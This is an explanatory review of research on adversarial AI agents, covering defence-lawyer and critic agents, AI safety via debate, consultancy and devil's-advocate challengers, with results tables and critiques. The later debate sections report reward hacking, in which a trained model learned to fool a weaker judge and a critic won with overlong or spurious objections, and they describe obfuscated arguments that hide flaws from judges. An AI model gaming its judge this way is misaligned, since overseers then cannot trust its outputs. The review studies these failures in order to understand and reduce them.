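Court records describe the facts largely as the prosecution sees them, so a model that reads them tends to convict. To fix this, Jeong and Lee instructed a defence lawyer agent to look for reasonable doubt, quote the facts of the case and reply "No Objection" if the ruling is sound. They instructed the judge agent to accept only the points that fit the facts. They also tested the system without the lawyer, and with an ordinary critic in its place. They used Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, and took the innocent defendants from real cases that earlier researchers had rewritten.

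| Version | Innocent defendants judged guilty | Guilty defendants judged innocent |
|---|---|---|
| No lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary critic | 56.4% | 2.0% |
| Defence lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% |

The critic's role mattered. Results were worse with the ordinary critic than with no critic at all. Jeong and Lee's explanation is that a model accepts the account it is given unless it is told to look for reasons to doubt it.

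But the lawyer didn't make the system more accurate on these cases. It reduced wrongful convictions by 15.6 percentage points and increased wrongful acquittals by 19.6. With equal numbers of innocent and guilty defendants, the system would be wrong 22.4% of the time with the lawyer and 20.4% without. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the lawyer acts as a counterweight and doesn't improve the reasoning. In a criminal court, fewer wrongful convictions may justify more wrongful acquittals, since most people consider it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. The library director has no such reason to lean towards rejecting plans.

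The results on real cases are better. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals. A simpler version of the pipeline without a lawyer judged 84.5% of the innocent defendants guilty, and the full system reduced that to 16.7%. Wrongful acquittals rose from 10.0% to 31.3%. That makes 1,921 wrong verdicts for the simpler version and 758 for the full system. Acquitting everyone would have produced 1,291, so the full system did not improve only by acquitting more people. The lawyer may not account for all of the improvement, though. On the rewritten cases, the simpler version did worse than the full system did with only its lawyer removed, so the two differ in some other way as well.

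The effect also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. With Llama 3.1, another small open-weight model, the full system judged 46.4% of innocent Korean defendants guilty, compared with 36.7% for the simpler pipeline. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rate barely changed. When Jeong and Lee gave Qwen's lawyer a milder prompt, the rate on the Korean cases went back up from 16.7% to 58.8%.

When Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to a model that earlier researchers had trained to recognise innocence, the combined system acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants. This failure may be the most useful result for developers, because an agent that argues for one side helps only if the system is already biased towards the other. Developers should therefore measure that bias before choosing the agent's role.

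In one of the tests, police investigators read the lawyer agent's arguments in 50 of the Korean cases and rated them 4.42 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.87 for arguments from another multi-agent system. The investigators did not decide the cases. A lawyer agent that argues equally well for guilty and innocent defendants could get high ratings and still mislead the person deciding the case.

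### A critic and agents that anticipate each other

Kostka and Chudziak tested a critic agent on a decision about how an invented technology company should divide $12 million a year among edge computing, quantum computing and blockchain. Three agents discussed the decision, one focusing on technical evidence, one on long-term opportunity and one on cost and practicality. The critic looked for weak logic, unsupported claims and constraints they had overlooked, but offered no plan of its own.

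Some versions also used theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. They did this only through a prompt, which told each agent to predict what another agent would argue before making its own point.

| Version | Argument quality (1 to 5) | Share of turns with a real counterargument | Risks that the final plan dealt with | Changes of position per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
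| Critic only | 3.00 | 0.21 | 26.25% | 0.50 |
| Theory of mind only | 3.15 | 0.21 | 22.5% | 1.00 |
| Both | 3.43 | 0.38 | 48.75% | 1.75 |

Adding the critic improved on the base version in every comparison, and adding a theory-of-mind prompt, which tells the agents to anticipate each other, improved the results again. More surprisingly, the prompt without the critic did about as well as the critic alone and led to more changes of position. A developer who can't afford another agent could start with that prompt.

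The combined gains are close to the sum of the gains from each method alone, although Kostka and Chudziak describe the combination as synergy. For risks dealt with, the separate gains of 26.25 and 22.5 points add up to exactly the combined gain of 48.75 points. For argument quality, the separate gains total 0.65 and the combined gain was 0.68. There is little sign that one method strengthens the other.

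These scores all rate the discussion and the resulting plan. A language model assigned them without being told which version it was rating, and Kostka and Chudziak did not check its ratings against human experts. They used only one business case, and no executive read the plans or chose an investment. The versions with a critic also ran for more turns, so some of the benefit may have come from longer discussion. A fairer comparison would give the base version the same number of turns by prompting the three agents to continue.

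## Are people more accurate after two AIs argue opposite answers?

Debate is easier to test than most kinds of opposition, because researchers can have two agents argue over a question with a known answer and count how many people end up right. In the two fullest experiments with human judges, people who followed a debate were more accurate than in their own first answers, by about 7 percentage points in one experiment and 16 in the other. People who dealt with a single agent, assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, did not improve on average. This comparison makes debate look better than it would against a typical AI adviser, because most AI advisers are right far more than half the time.

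### Why a lie should be harder to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

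"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the person leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The person only has to follow this one line of argument, without comparing every destination or thinking of the passport problem themselves.

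The person in this example changed sides twice and would have chosen the wrong answer if they had stopped after Alice's objection. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to end when one agent gives up, even if the judge already feels sure.

The idea also has a mathematical version. Suppose the judge can run a quick check, H, that returns "true" or "false". Alone, the judge can settle only questions q that H answers directly. If an agent may offer an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form

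∃x H(q, x)

which means that some argument x passes the check. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some argument x passes the check whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds a layer. With enough turns and perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

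For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below one million, a figure the judge can't check. She also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

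The argument therefore needs a judge who can recognise the decisive point when the debate reaches it. Unlike questions about prime numbers, most practical questions don't guarantee that the judge can do this. Two agents could argue for hours about whether people would use a library after 6 p.m. without reaching a fact that its director can check from a desk.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the obfuscated argument, a dishonest argument whose flaw is so well hidden that the honest opponent can only guess where it is. The paper treats this as an open problem for debate.

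A simpler trick is to make a weak case sound stronger than it is. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a technique such as extra length or professional jargon. Verdicts shifted towards the side that used it, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

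### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether having an opponent helps the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a session in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant. The researchers assign the consultant one of two answers at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. They let the consultant write twice as much per round as each debater, so that both formats contain the same amount of argument.

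Consultancy is meant to be a worst case. An AI system trained to win people's approval may learn to sound right instead of being right, and a consultant defending a wrong answer does this on purpose. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In a debate, one agent always argues for the truth. The comparison therefore shows whether an honest opponent protects people from an expert they can't trust, but not whether debate is better than a good adviser.

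Most of the experiments also differ from the original game that Irving and colleagues describe, in which agents choose their own answers and may agree. In these experiments, researchers assign the answers, so one agent has to defend a falsehood, and both are contrived dissenters of the kind Nemeth criticised.

### The first gains came from a hidden text

The early experiments used questions about short stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges a short time to read the story and found that debates of one and two turns did not help them answer. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from judges and found that debate helped them answer.

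In that experiment, pairs of human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and defended opposite answers to a hard question about it. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues think debate helped in their experiment but not in Parrish's because their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and the story was hidden from the judges.

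Hiding the story from the judge probably matters most. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose it, and Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opposing debater always has a reason to show the judge that passage. Disagreement helped in much the same way in the hidden-profile experiments.

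In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides, before anyone could answer the latest point. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judges and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, both people and models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then used AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question without one.

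Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that on code and logic tasks without hidden information, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic without that ability will attack a sound answer as readily as a faulty one, so its objections don't help the judge tell them apart.

These results don't establish whether debate helps people who can look up the same facts as the agents, or who already have an opinion. Two other experiments, from 2025 and 2026, tested people on real factual claims.

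### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

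Each person first gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of discussion with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, all of which could cite reference sources. The person could question the AIs in each round and gave a final answer at the end. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate, everyone** | 63.2% | 70.1% |
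| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| **Consultancy, everyone** | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

People were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. These figures compare final scores after debate and consultancy, so they don't measure how much each group improved. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate relative to their first answers. The gaps differ because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate.

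The changes of mind show where the advantage came from. People with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions under either method. For this group, then, debate fixed no more mistakes than consultancy did, and its whole advantage lay in the right answers that people kept. Sceptics changed their minds in similar ways under both methods. (The test that compares 8.6% with 22.9% treats every session as independent, although most people judged several claims, so it overstates the certainty somewhat.)

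The consultancy sessions also provide the two measures of reliance used earlier. When the consultant was right and the person had been wrong, people switched in 62 of 83 cases, a RAIR of 75%. When the consultant argued fluently for a false claim, with references and no opponent to answer it, people who had been right kept their answer in 69 of 140 cases, an RSR of 49%.

Confidence improved less than accuracy. Among people with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence still rose by 9.9 points after debate, compared with 20.0 points after consultancy.

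The Brier score measures confidence and accuracy together. It is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Someone who answered "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence was only slightly more informative than that after a debate, and less informative after consultancy.

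### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested a more recent model on subjects that most people understand only vaguely, such as nuclear fusion, mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 participants judged one case, and no text was hidden from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

In one example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them.

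Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The starting score of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, largely because of the study's design. Before the specific question, each person said what they believed about the general subject, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. The researchers kept the numbers with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, randomly removing some responses where necessary. They also wrote each false statement to fit the wrong general belief. Only 9 of the 45 people with that belief chose the true statement at first, compared with 29 of the 47 whose general belief was right.

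Bad luck seems to explain the rest. Two other groups also judged a debate alone before a group discussion, and they started close to 50%.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 18 | 14 |
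| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

The headline gain of 16 points comes from the debate group that started with the lowest accuracy and improved the most. Across all three debate groups, right answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48.5%) to 190 (58.6%), so 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect. This is still a real improvement, since 58 people corrected a mistake and only 25 gave up a right answer.

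It is less clear whether debate beat consultancy. A significant gain for one method but not the other doesn't show that the two differ. A simple test on the final scores of the debate-only and consultancy groups, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives a p-value of about 0.25, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in four if the methods were equally good. Comparing how much each group's score changed gives about 0.03, before correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Including all 324 debate judges gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the gap in final scores, which is still not significant. The result is in the same direction as that of the COVID-19 experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that debate is better.

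Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the subject beyond the disputed point. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general subject. They had been right 50.6% of the time on the first question and were right 58.4% of the time on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. Because this score is close to the debate-only group's 57.6%, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the transfer remains unproven.

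Confidence rose after both methods. In consultancy it went from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though accuracy fell slightly. In the debate-only group it went from 58 to 68. The 45 people in that group who began with a wrong general belief also became more confident, from 61 to 70, although 25 of them still had the wrong answer.

After a debate, answers given with high confidence were right more often. In a pool of people who had judged debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. These confident answers made up little more than a quarter of the total, so an organisation that acted only on them would have to settle most cases another way.

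### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also took individual judges' separate answers and combined them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the extra accuracy. If each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

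p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Individuals were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the majority votes achieved. Voting improves accuracy only when judges are right more often than wrong, and otherwise makes it worse. In groups where most members began with a wrong general belief, the accuracy of majority votes rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so most votes were still wrong.

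Discussing the question in small groups after the debate did not make people more accurate. Among the 127 people who did so, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by another five points. A manager who wants several opinions on a debate would do better to collect them separately than to call a meeting.

AI judges, by contrast, had mixed results. When Carro and colleagues had language models judge the debates without giving them any prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small open-weight model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small models were also far more accurate when the true side's argument came first. Debate itself did not reliably improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven AI judges. Developers therefore can't assume that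 a debate that helps people will also help a model judging in their place.

### Would an ordinary adviser do better?

The AI judges' scores before the debate weaken the case for debate more than their scores after it. On the questions where people were right 58.6% of the time after the debate, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time with no debate at all. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the eight models tested, scored 68.2%. Anyone who copied one of these models' answers would probably have been right more often than the people who read two copies of a stronger model argue.

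Copying isn't what people do with advice, as the physicians in the first section showed, so the COVID-19 experiment offers a fairer comparison. People ended up right in 183 of the 218 sessions where the consultant argued for the truth (84%), and in 86 of the 230 where it argued for a falsehood (37%). If people responded in the same way to an adviser that is right a share a of the time, their final accuracy would be

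0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

This gives about 60%, the result for consultancy, when a = 0.5, and about 70%, the result for debate, when a is about 0.7. By this estimate, people would be more accurate with an adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. The estimate is rough because real advisers make more of their mistakes on hard questions, where people also need the most help, and because people may treat an adviser differently once they know its record.

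Defenders of debate can fairly reply that it is meant for cases where nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or where the adviser may have reasons to mislead. In those cases the 37% matters more than the 84%. Debate limits the damage from a bad adviser, but when the adviser is good, it exposes the person to a skilled case for the wrong answer. For a library director using a reputable model on a routine question, that drawback may well outweigh the protection. Debate makes more sense when the supplier that wants to sell the kiosks also provides the adviser.

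### When people can choose whom to hear

In all these experiments the judge had to face both sides. Many products let users decide which agents to listen to, and an eye-tracking study suggests this choice matters. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, built a system in which GPT-4 plays several characters who discuss a controversial topic such as universal basic income. They compared it with another two-sided display, a search engine that lists arguments for and against side by side, rather than with a single adviser. Forty students used both systems, and the researchers analysed the eye movements of 39.

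Shi and colleagues expected the debate to draw more attention to opposing views. Those views received 52.6% of eye fixations in the debate system and 54.7% in the search engine, a small difference in the opposite direction and well within chance. Opinions changed little, and by about the same amount, with either system. Most of the topics had no right answer, and they did not measure accuracy.

The students' choices help explain the result. They could add, remove and replace characters, and on average they picked almost one more ally than opponent. Students who chose more opponents changed their views more, but they may have been more open-minded to begin with.

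The 52.6% figure may make students' attention look more balanced than it was. The measure divides attention by the number of characters on each side, so someone who picks three allies and one opponent, and reads each for the same time, scores a balanced 50%. The analysis also left out the sessions in which the debate failed completely because the student looked at only one side.

Students who scored as less open-minded on a questionnaire generally looked less at opposing views. The one hopeful sign was that the debate system seemed to weaken this tendency, but the effect was not statistically significant, so it only justifies another study.

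### What happens when debaters train to win

The agents in the COVID-19 and science experiments argued because they were prompted to. Irving and colleagues expected agents to become honest through training, as lies kept losing debates. They expected that people could then often rely on an agent's answer without holding a debate. Experiments with agents that were only prompted to debate don't test this.

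Training debaters has begun to improve judges' accuracy, but with models rather than people as judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes debaters that learned by arguing against each other about short stories, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the resulting gain in the judge's accuracy at about 4%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it received, and the critic's reward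 was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a problem called reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an automatic answer checker. The two-point gain is small. The more important result is that accuracy held up as training continued, because on problems without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

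The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

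No person judged these training debates, so they don't show whether trained debaters would make people more accurate. A critic trained on human verdicts would learn to use whatever persuades people. In the detective-story experiment, longer arguments appeared to sway people too, though the effect of length alone was not statistically significant.

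## Does one AI challenger improve decisions?

A debate needs two agents and two prepared cases. A simpler design adds one agent to an existing process and has it argue against an AI adviser's recommendation, a group's majority view, or the answer a user has just given. The evidence that this improves decisions is limited. One experiment found a small gain in accuracy. Another found a large gain, but its agent did two jobs besides arguing. In two more, challengers made people less likely to follow bad advice but also less likely to follow good advice. The effect depends heavily on what the agent argues against, whether it responds to replies, and when it speaks.

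### Four challengers for groups that predict crime

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, were the first to try having a language model play devil's advocate in groups that already had an AI adviser. They analysed data from 350 people in 120 groups, all of which started with three members. Each group considered eight real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first predicted alone, then saw the prediction of the AI adviser, RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and made a final prediction. The group's decision was the majority's final prediction.

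The researchers had deliberately weakened RiskComp by removing the records of Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. It was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of cases involving such defendants. Participants had little chance of noticing this weakness, because the eight defendants they practised on included none from the excluded group, and RiskComp was right about six of them. In the group tasks, a quarter of the defendants were from the excluded group, and RiskComp's expected accuracy fell to about 56%.

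Some groups talked among themselves. The others had a challenger that ran on GPT-3.5 and argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's own first majority. Each type of challenger had a static and an interactive version. The static version posted three objections of under 20 words at the start and nothing after that. The interactive version classified every chat message as analysis, a question or neither. It responded to analysis with a sentence or two questioning the reasoning, but only if the participant took the side it was meant to oppose.

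Only the interactive challenger that argued against the AI significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269 (p = 0.047). The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome can't exceed 0.5, so the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or about half an extra correct decision for every eight made.

The improvement that Chiang and colleagues reported is a fragile result. They compared four challengers with the same control groups, and even if none of the challengers had any effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 almost one time in five. The improvement also came mainly from the familiar kinds of case. No challenger significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, which is the main reason for having one.

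Chiang and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. They told the challenger what RiskComp had predicted but not how they had trained it. The challenger could ask whether the prediction was sound, and in one group the static version asked whether the model was biased against Black defendants. But it could not know that RiskComp's training data included no defendants like this one. In the library example, the critic was useful because it had the pilot branch's report. Without that report, it could only have asked the director whether 80% was realistic.

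Surprisingly, groups that saw the three objections from the static challenger of the AI seemed to follow RiskComp slightly *more* when RiskComp was right (0.200 standard deviations, p = 0.062). This may be noise, but it could also happen if people found the objections weak and trusted the advice more as a result. That extra trust is welcome when the advice is good, but it would be false assurance when the advice is bad.

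### Why attacking the majority did less

Neither challenger of the majority view had a detectable effect on accuracy. Across the four designs, groups whose challenger argued against the AI did somewhat better than those whose challenger argued against the majority, but this difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so there may be no real difference to explain.

Chiang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The language model's arguments may have been too weak to persuade people who already agreed with each other, which human devil's advocates also often fail to do. Or challenging the members' own view may have hurt their confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussion length fits the second explanation. Groups whose interactive challenger opposed the AI wrote about 198 more words than control groups, and had longer discussions than groups whose interactive challenger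 opposed the majority.

The structure of the task suggests another reason. There were only two possible answers, so arguing against one meant arguing for the other:

| Group's first majority | RiskComp | Challenger of the AI argues for | Challenger of the majority argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | Will reoffend | Won't reoffend | Won't reoffend |
| Will reoffend | Won't reoffend | Will reoffend | Won't reoffend |

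When the group and the adviser, RiskComp, agreed, both challengers defended the same answer. They differed only when the group and RiskComp disagreed. In those cases, the challenger of the AI sided with the group, and the challenger of the majority sided with RiskComp. RiskComp was right little more than half the time on these tasks, so another argument for its answer was of little help. With a better adviser, the challenger of the majority could easily be the more useful of the two, but the experiment used only one adviser, so it didn't test this.

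A developer who copies the winning design should therefore know why it won, because challenging the AI but not the people may be a good approach only where the AI performs poorly.

### The most accurate groups thought they had done worst

Participants with the interactive challenger to the AI rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any condition, compared with 4.42 for those with the static challenger. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82 compared with 4.41 in the control groups.

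Chiang and colleagues conjecture that constant argument made people uncomfortable, even as it improved their decisions. Human groups that used devil's advocacy in the 1980s also made better plans but were less satisfied. A kinder reading is that the ratings were more realistic, because people who have heard an objection to each of their reasons know how shaky a prediction about a stranger's next two years is. The experiment can't separate discomfort from realism, because participants didn't report how sure they were of each answer.

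A company that chose among these designs by asking users how well they had done would have rejected the most accurate one. Users rated the interactive versions as better and more collaborative than the static ones, so their ratings don't suggest that the challenger itself was the problem.

The chat logs give a worse impression of the challenger. It sometimes repeated itself until people decided to ignore it ("Let the devil dance by its own"), and it kept raising facts that the defendants' profiles didn't contain. It was also slow, and the conversation had often moved on by the time it finished its three steps. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and a newer model would presumably repeat itself less and keep up better.

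Another reason for caution is that the analysis covers only people who finished all eight tasks, and Chiang and colleagues did not record why others left. Each condition ended up with between 17 and 28 groups. If an argumentative agent drives away impatient people, the remaining groups will look more careful than if everyone had stayed.

### Attacking the user's own answer

A challenger can also be aimed at an individual decision-maker. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI devil's advocate with an AI recommender and an AI analyser. 140 people sorted 20 short news texts into business, entertainment or politics. Each person answered, saw the AI's help and answered again. The recommender gave its own answer and highlighted the words behind it. The analyser gave no recommendation, but showed the words for and against every category and marked the two most likely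 categories. The devil's advocate highlighted only the words against the person's chosen category and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's own answer matched the person's.

In a pilot, people working without help judged about 80% of these texts correctly. The researchers gave half the participants an AI that was right 90% of the time and the other half one that was right 65% of the time, and told participants how accurate their AI was.

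With the better AI, people were most accurate when it simply recommended an answer. With the weaker AI, they were most accurate when it acted as an analyser, though only the advantage over the devil's advocate was significant. Ma and colleagues report that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance with both AIs.

A challenger that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance is unlikely to improve decisions overall when the AI is usually right. An AI that is right 90% of the time is wrong about 2 of the 20 texts and right about 18. If a challenger saves a person from one of the 2 errors but also talks them out of one of the 18 correct answers, it leaves their accuracy unchanged. A 50-point fall in overreliance is therefore cancelled by a rise of less than 6 points in underreliance. The weaker AI is wrong about 7 texts and right about 13, so it takes a rise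 of 8 points to cancel a fall of 14, and a challenger has a much better chance of improving accuracy.

(Overreliance has a slightly odd meaning here. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on texts that the AI had misjudged, including in the conditions where the person never saw the AI's answer. For the devil's advocate it is really the person's error rate on those texts.)

The more basic fault is that this devil's advocate objected to everything. People were right about four times in five, so roughly four in five of its objections were to correct answers. Because it always objected, users couldn't tell from an objection whether they were wrong. They seem to have noticed this, because they were reluctant to keep working with it at either level of accuracy.

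One result favours criticism. When both the person's first answer and the weaker AI's answer were wrong, people reached the right answer more often with the analyser or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. RAIR and RSR leave out these cases, and the physicians and their adviser in the first section corrected none of this kind. Ma and colleagues had too few such cases to run a statistical test, so the result is only a lead for further study.

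The experiment also tests the effect of always objecting more than the effect of objecting well, because highlighting a few words is a crude form of criticism. It had just over 20 people in each condition and used a task that most people find easy, so it provides little evidence of what a language model might achieve by explaining, in a sentence, why a text about a film studio's merger belongs under business.

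### Advice from one model and dissent from another

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, aimed the challenge at the AI's advice and let a second model make it. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same predictions from one model, which was wrong about 8 of the 20. The display varied:

- One group saw only the prediction.
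- Another also saw highlighted words that supported it.
- Another saw the prediction and its supporting words, then a line announcing that another model predicted the opposite, with the words that supported that.
- The last group saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

People shown the dissenting model agreed with the eight wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw a one-sided explanation (p < 0.001). They also agreed less often than people who saw both kinds of evidence from a single model (p = 0.009), so having more to read does not fully explain the effect. But accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues present the result as a success because overreliance fell without a loss of accuracy.

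But there was a cost, and flat accuracy is the evidence for it. Suppose agreement with the 8 wrong predictions falls by 15 percentage points. That gives the average person 1.2 more right answers. If the total score stays the same, the person must have lost 1.2 right answers among the other 12 reviews, which means rejecting good advice 10 points more often. (A small gain in accuracy could be hiding in the noise, but the experiment didn't detect one.)

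A later group of 45 people judged the reviews with no AI and were right 61% of the time, about the same as the model's 60%. People who saw a single explanation agreed with the model far more often than this unaided group happened to. Adding the dissenting model brought agreement back to about the unaided level, so the second model mostly cancelled the effect of the first while giving people more to read.

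That result was almost inevitable because the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Each review had two possible answers, so the dissenter was right exactly when the first model was wrong, which was on 8 of the 20 reviews. Because the dissenter appeared on every review, its presence didn't help readers tell which ones deserved suspicion. Across the test reviews, the two models disagreed only 10% of the time. A dissenter that appeared only in those cases would be a useful warning, but no one in the experiment saw it used that way.

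Reingold and colleagues also show how to produce a model that disagrees with a given verdict. They add the review in question to the training data with its label reversed and train a new model. With a training set of 320 reviews, the new model gave the opposite verdict on that review 91% of the time and was still right about 84% of the test reviews. Developers can therefore produce a reasonably accurate model that contradicts almost any recommendation, so the existence of an opposing case is not evidence that the recommendation is wrong.

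### Speaking only when the conversation needs it

Ma's devil's advocate spoke every time, and Chiang's interactive one answered any message on the wrong side. An obvious improvement is to let the agent decide whether a challenge would help. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, and their experiment has the most impressive result in this area.

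In this study, 138 groups of three did a hidden-profile task like the earlier one about pilots, except that they had to hire one of three academics. Ten attributes described each candidate. Everyone knew four of them, and each member alone knew two more. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which was candidate A with four, while each rival had three. But each member's own information pointed to a different person.

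A language model, GPT-5, followed the chat. Its control loop went like this:

1. Every ten seconds the system checks for new messages from participants.
2. If there is one, an evaluator scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be now: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to someone quiet, or a devil's advocate message.
3. If the highest score is 70 or less, nothing happens.
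4. If it is above 70, a generator writes that intervention in under 75 words.
5. If anyone has posted in the meantime, the system throws the message away and starts again.

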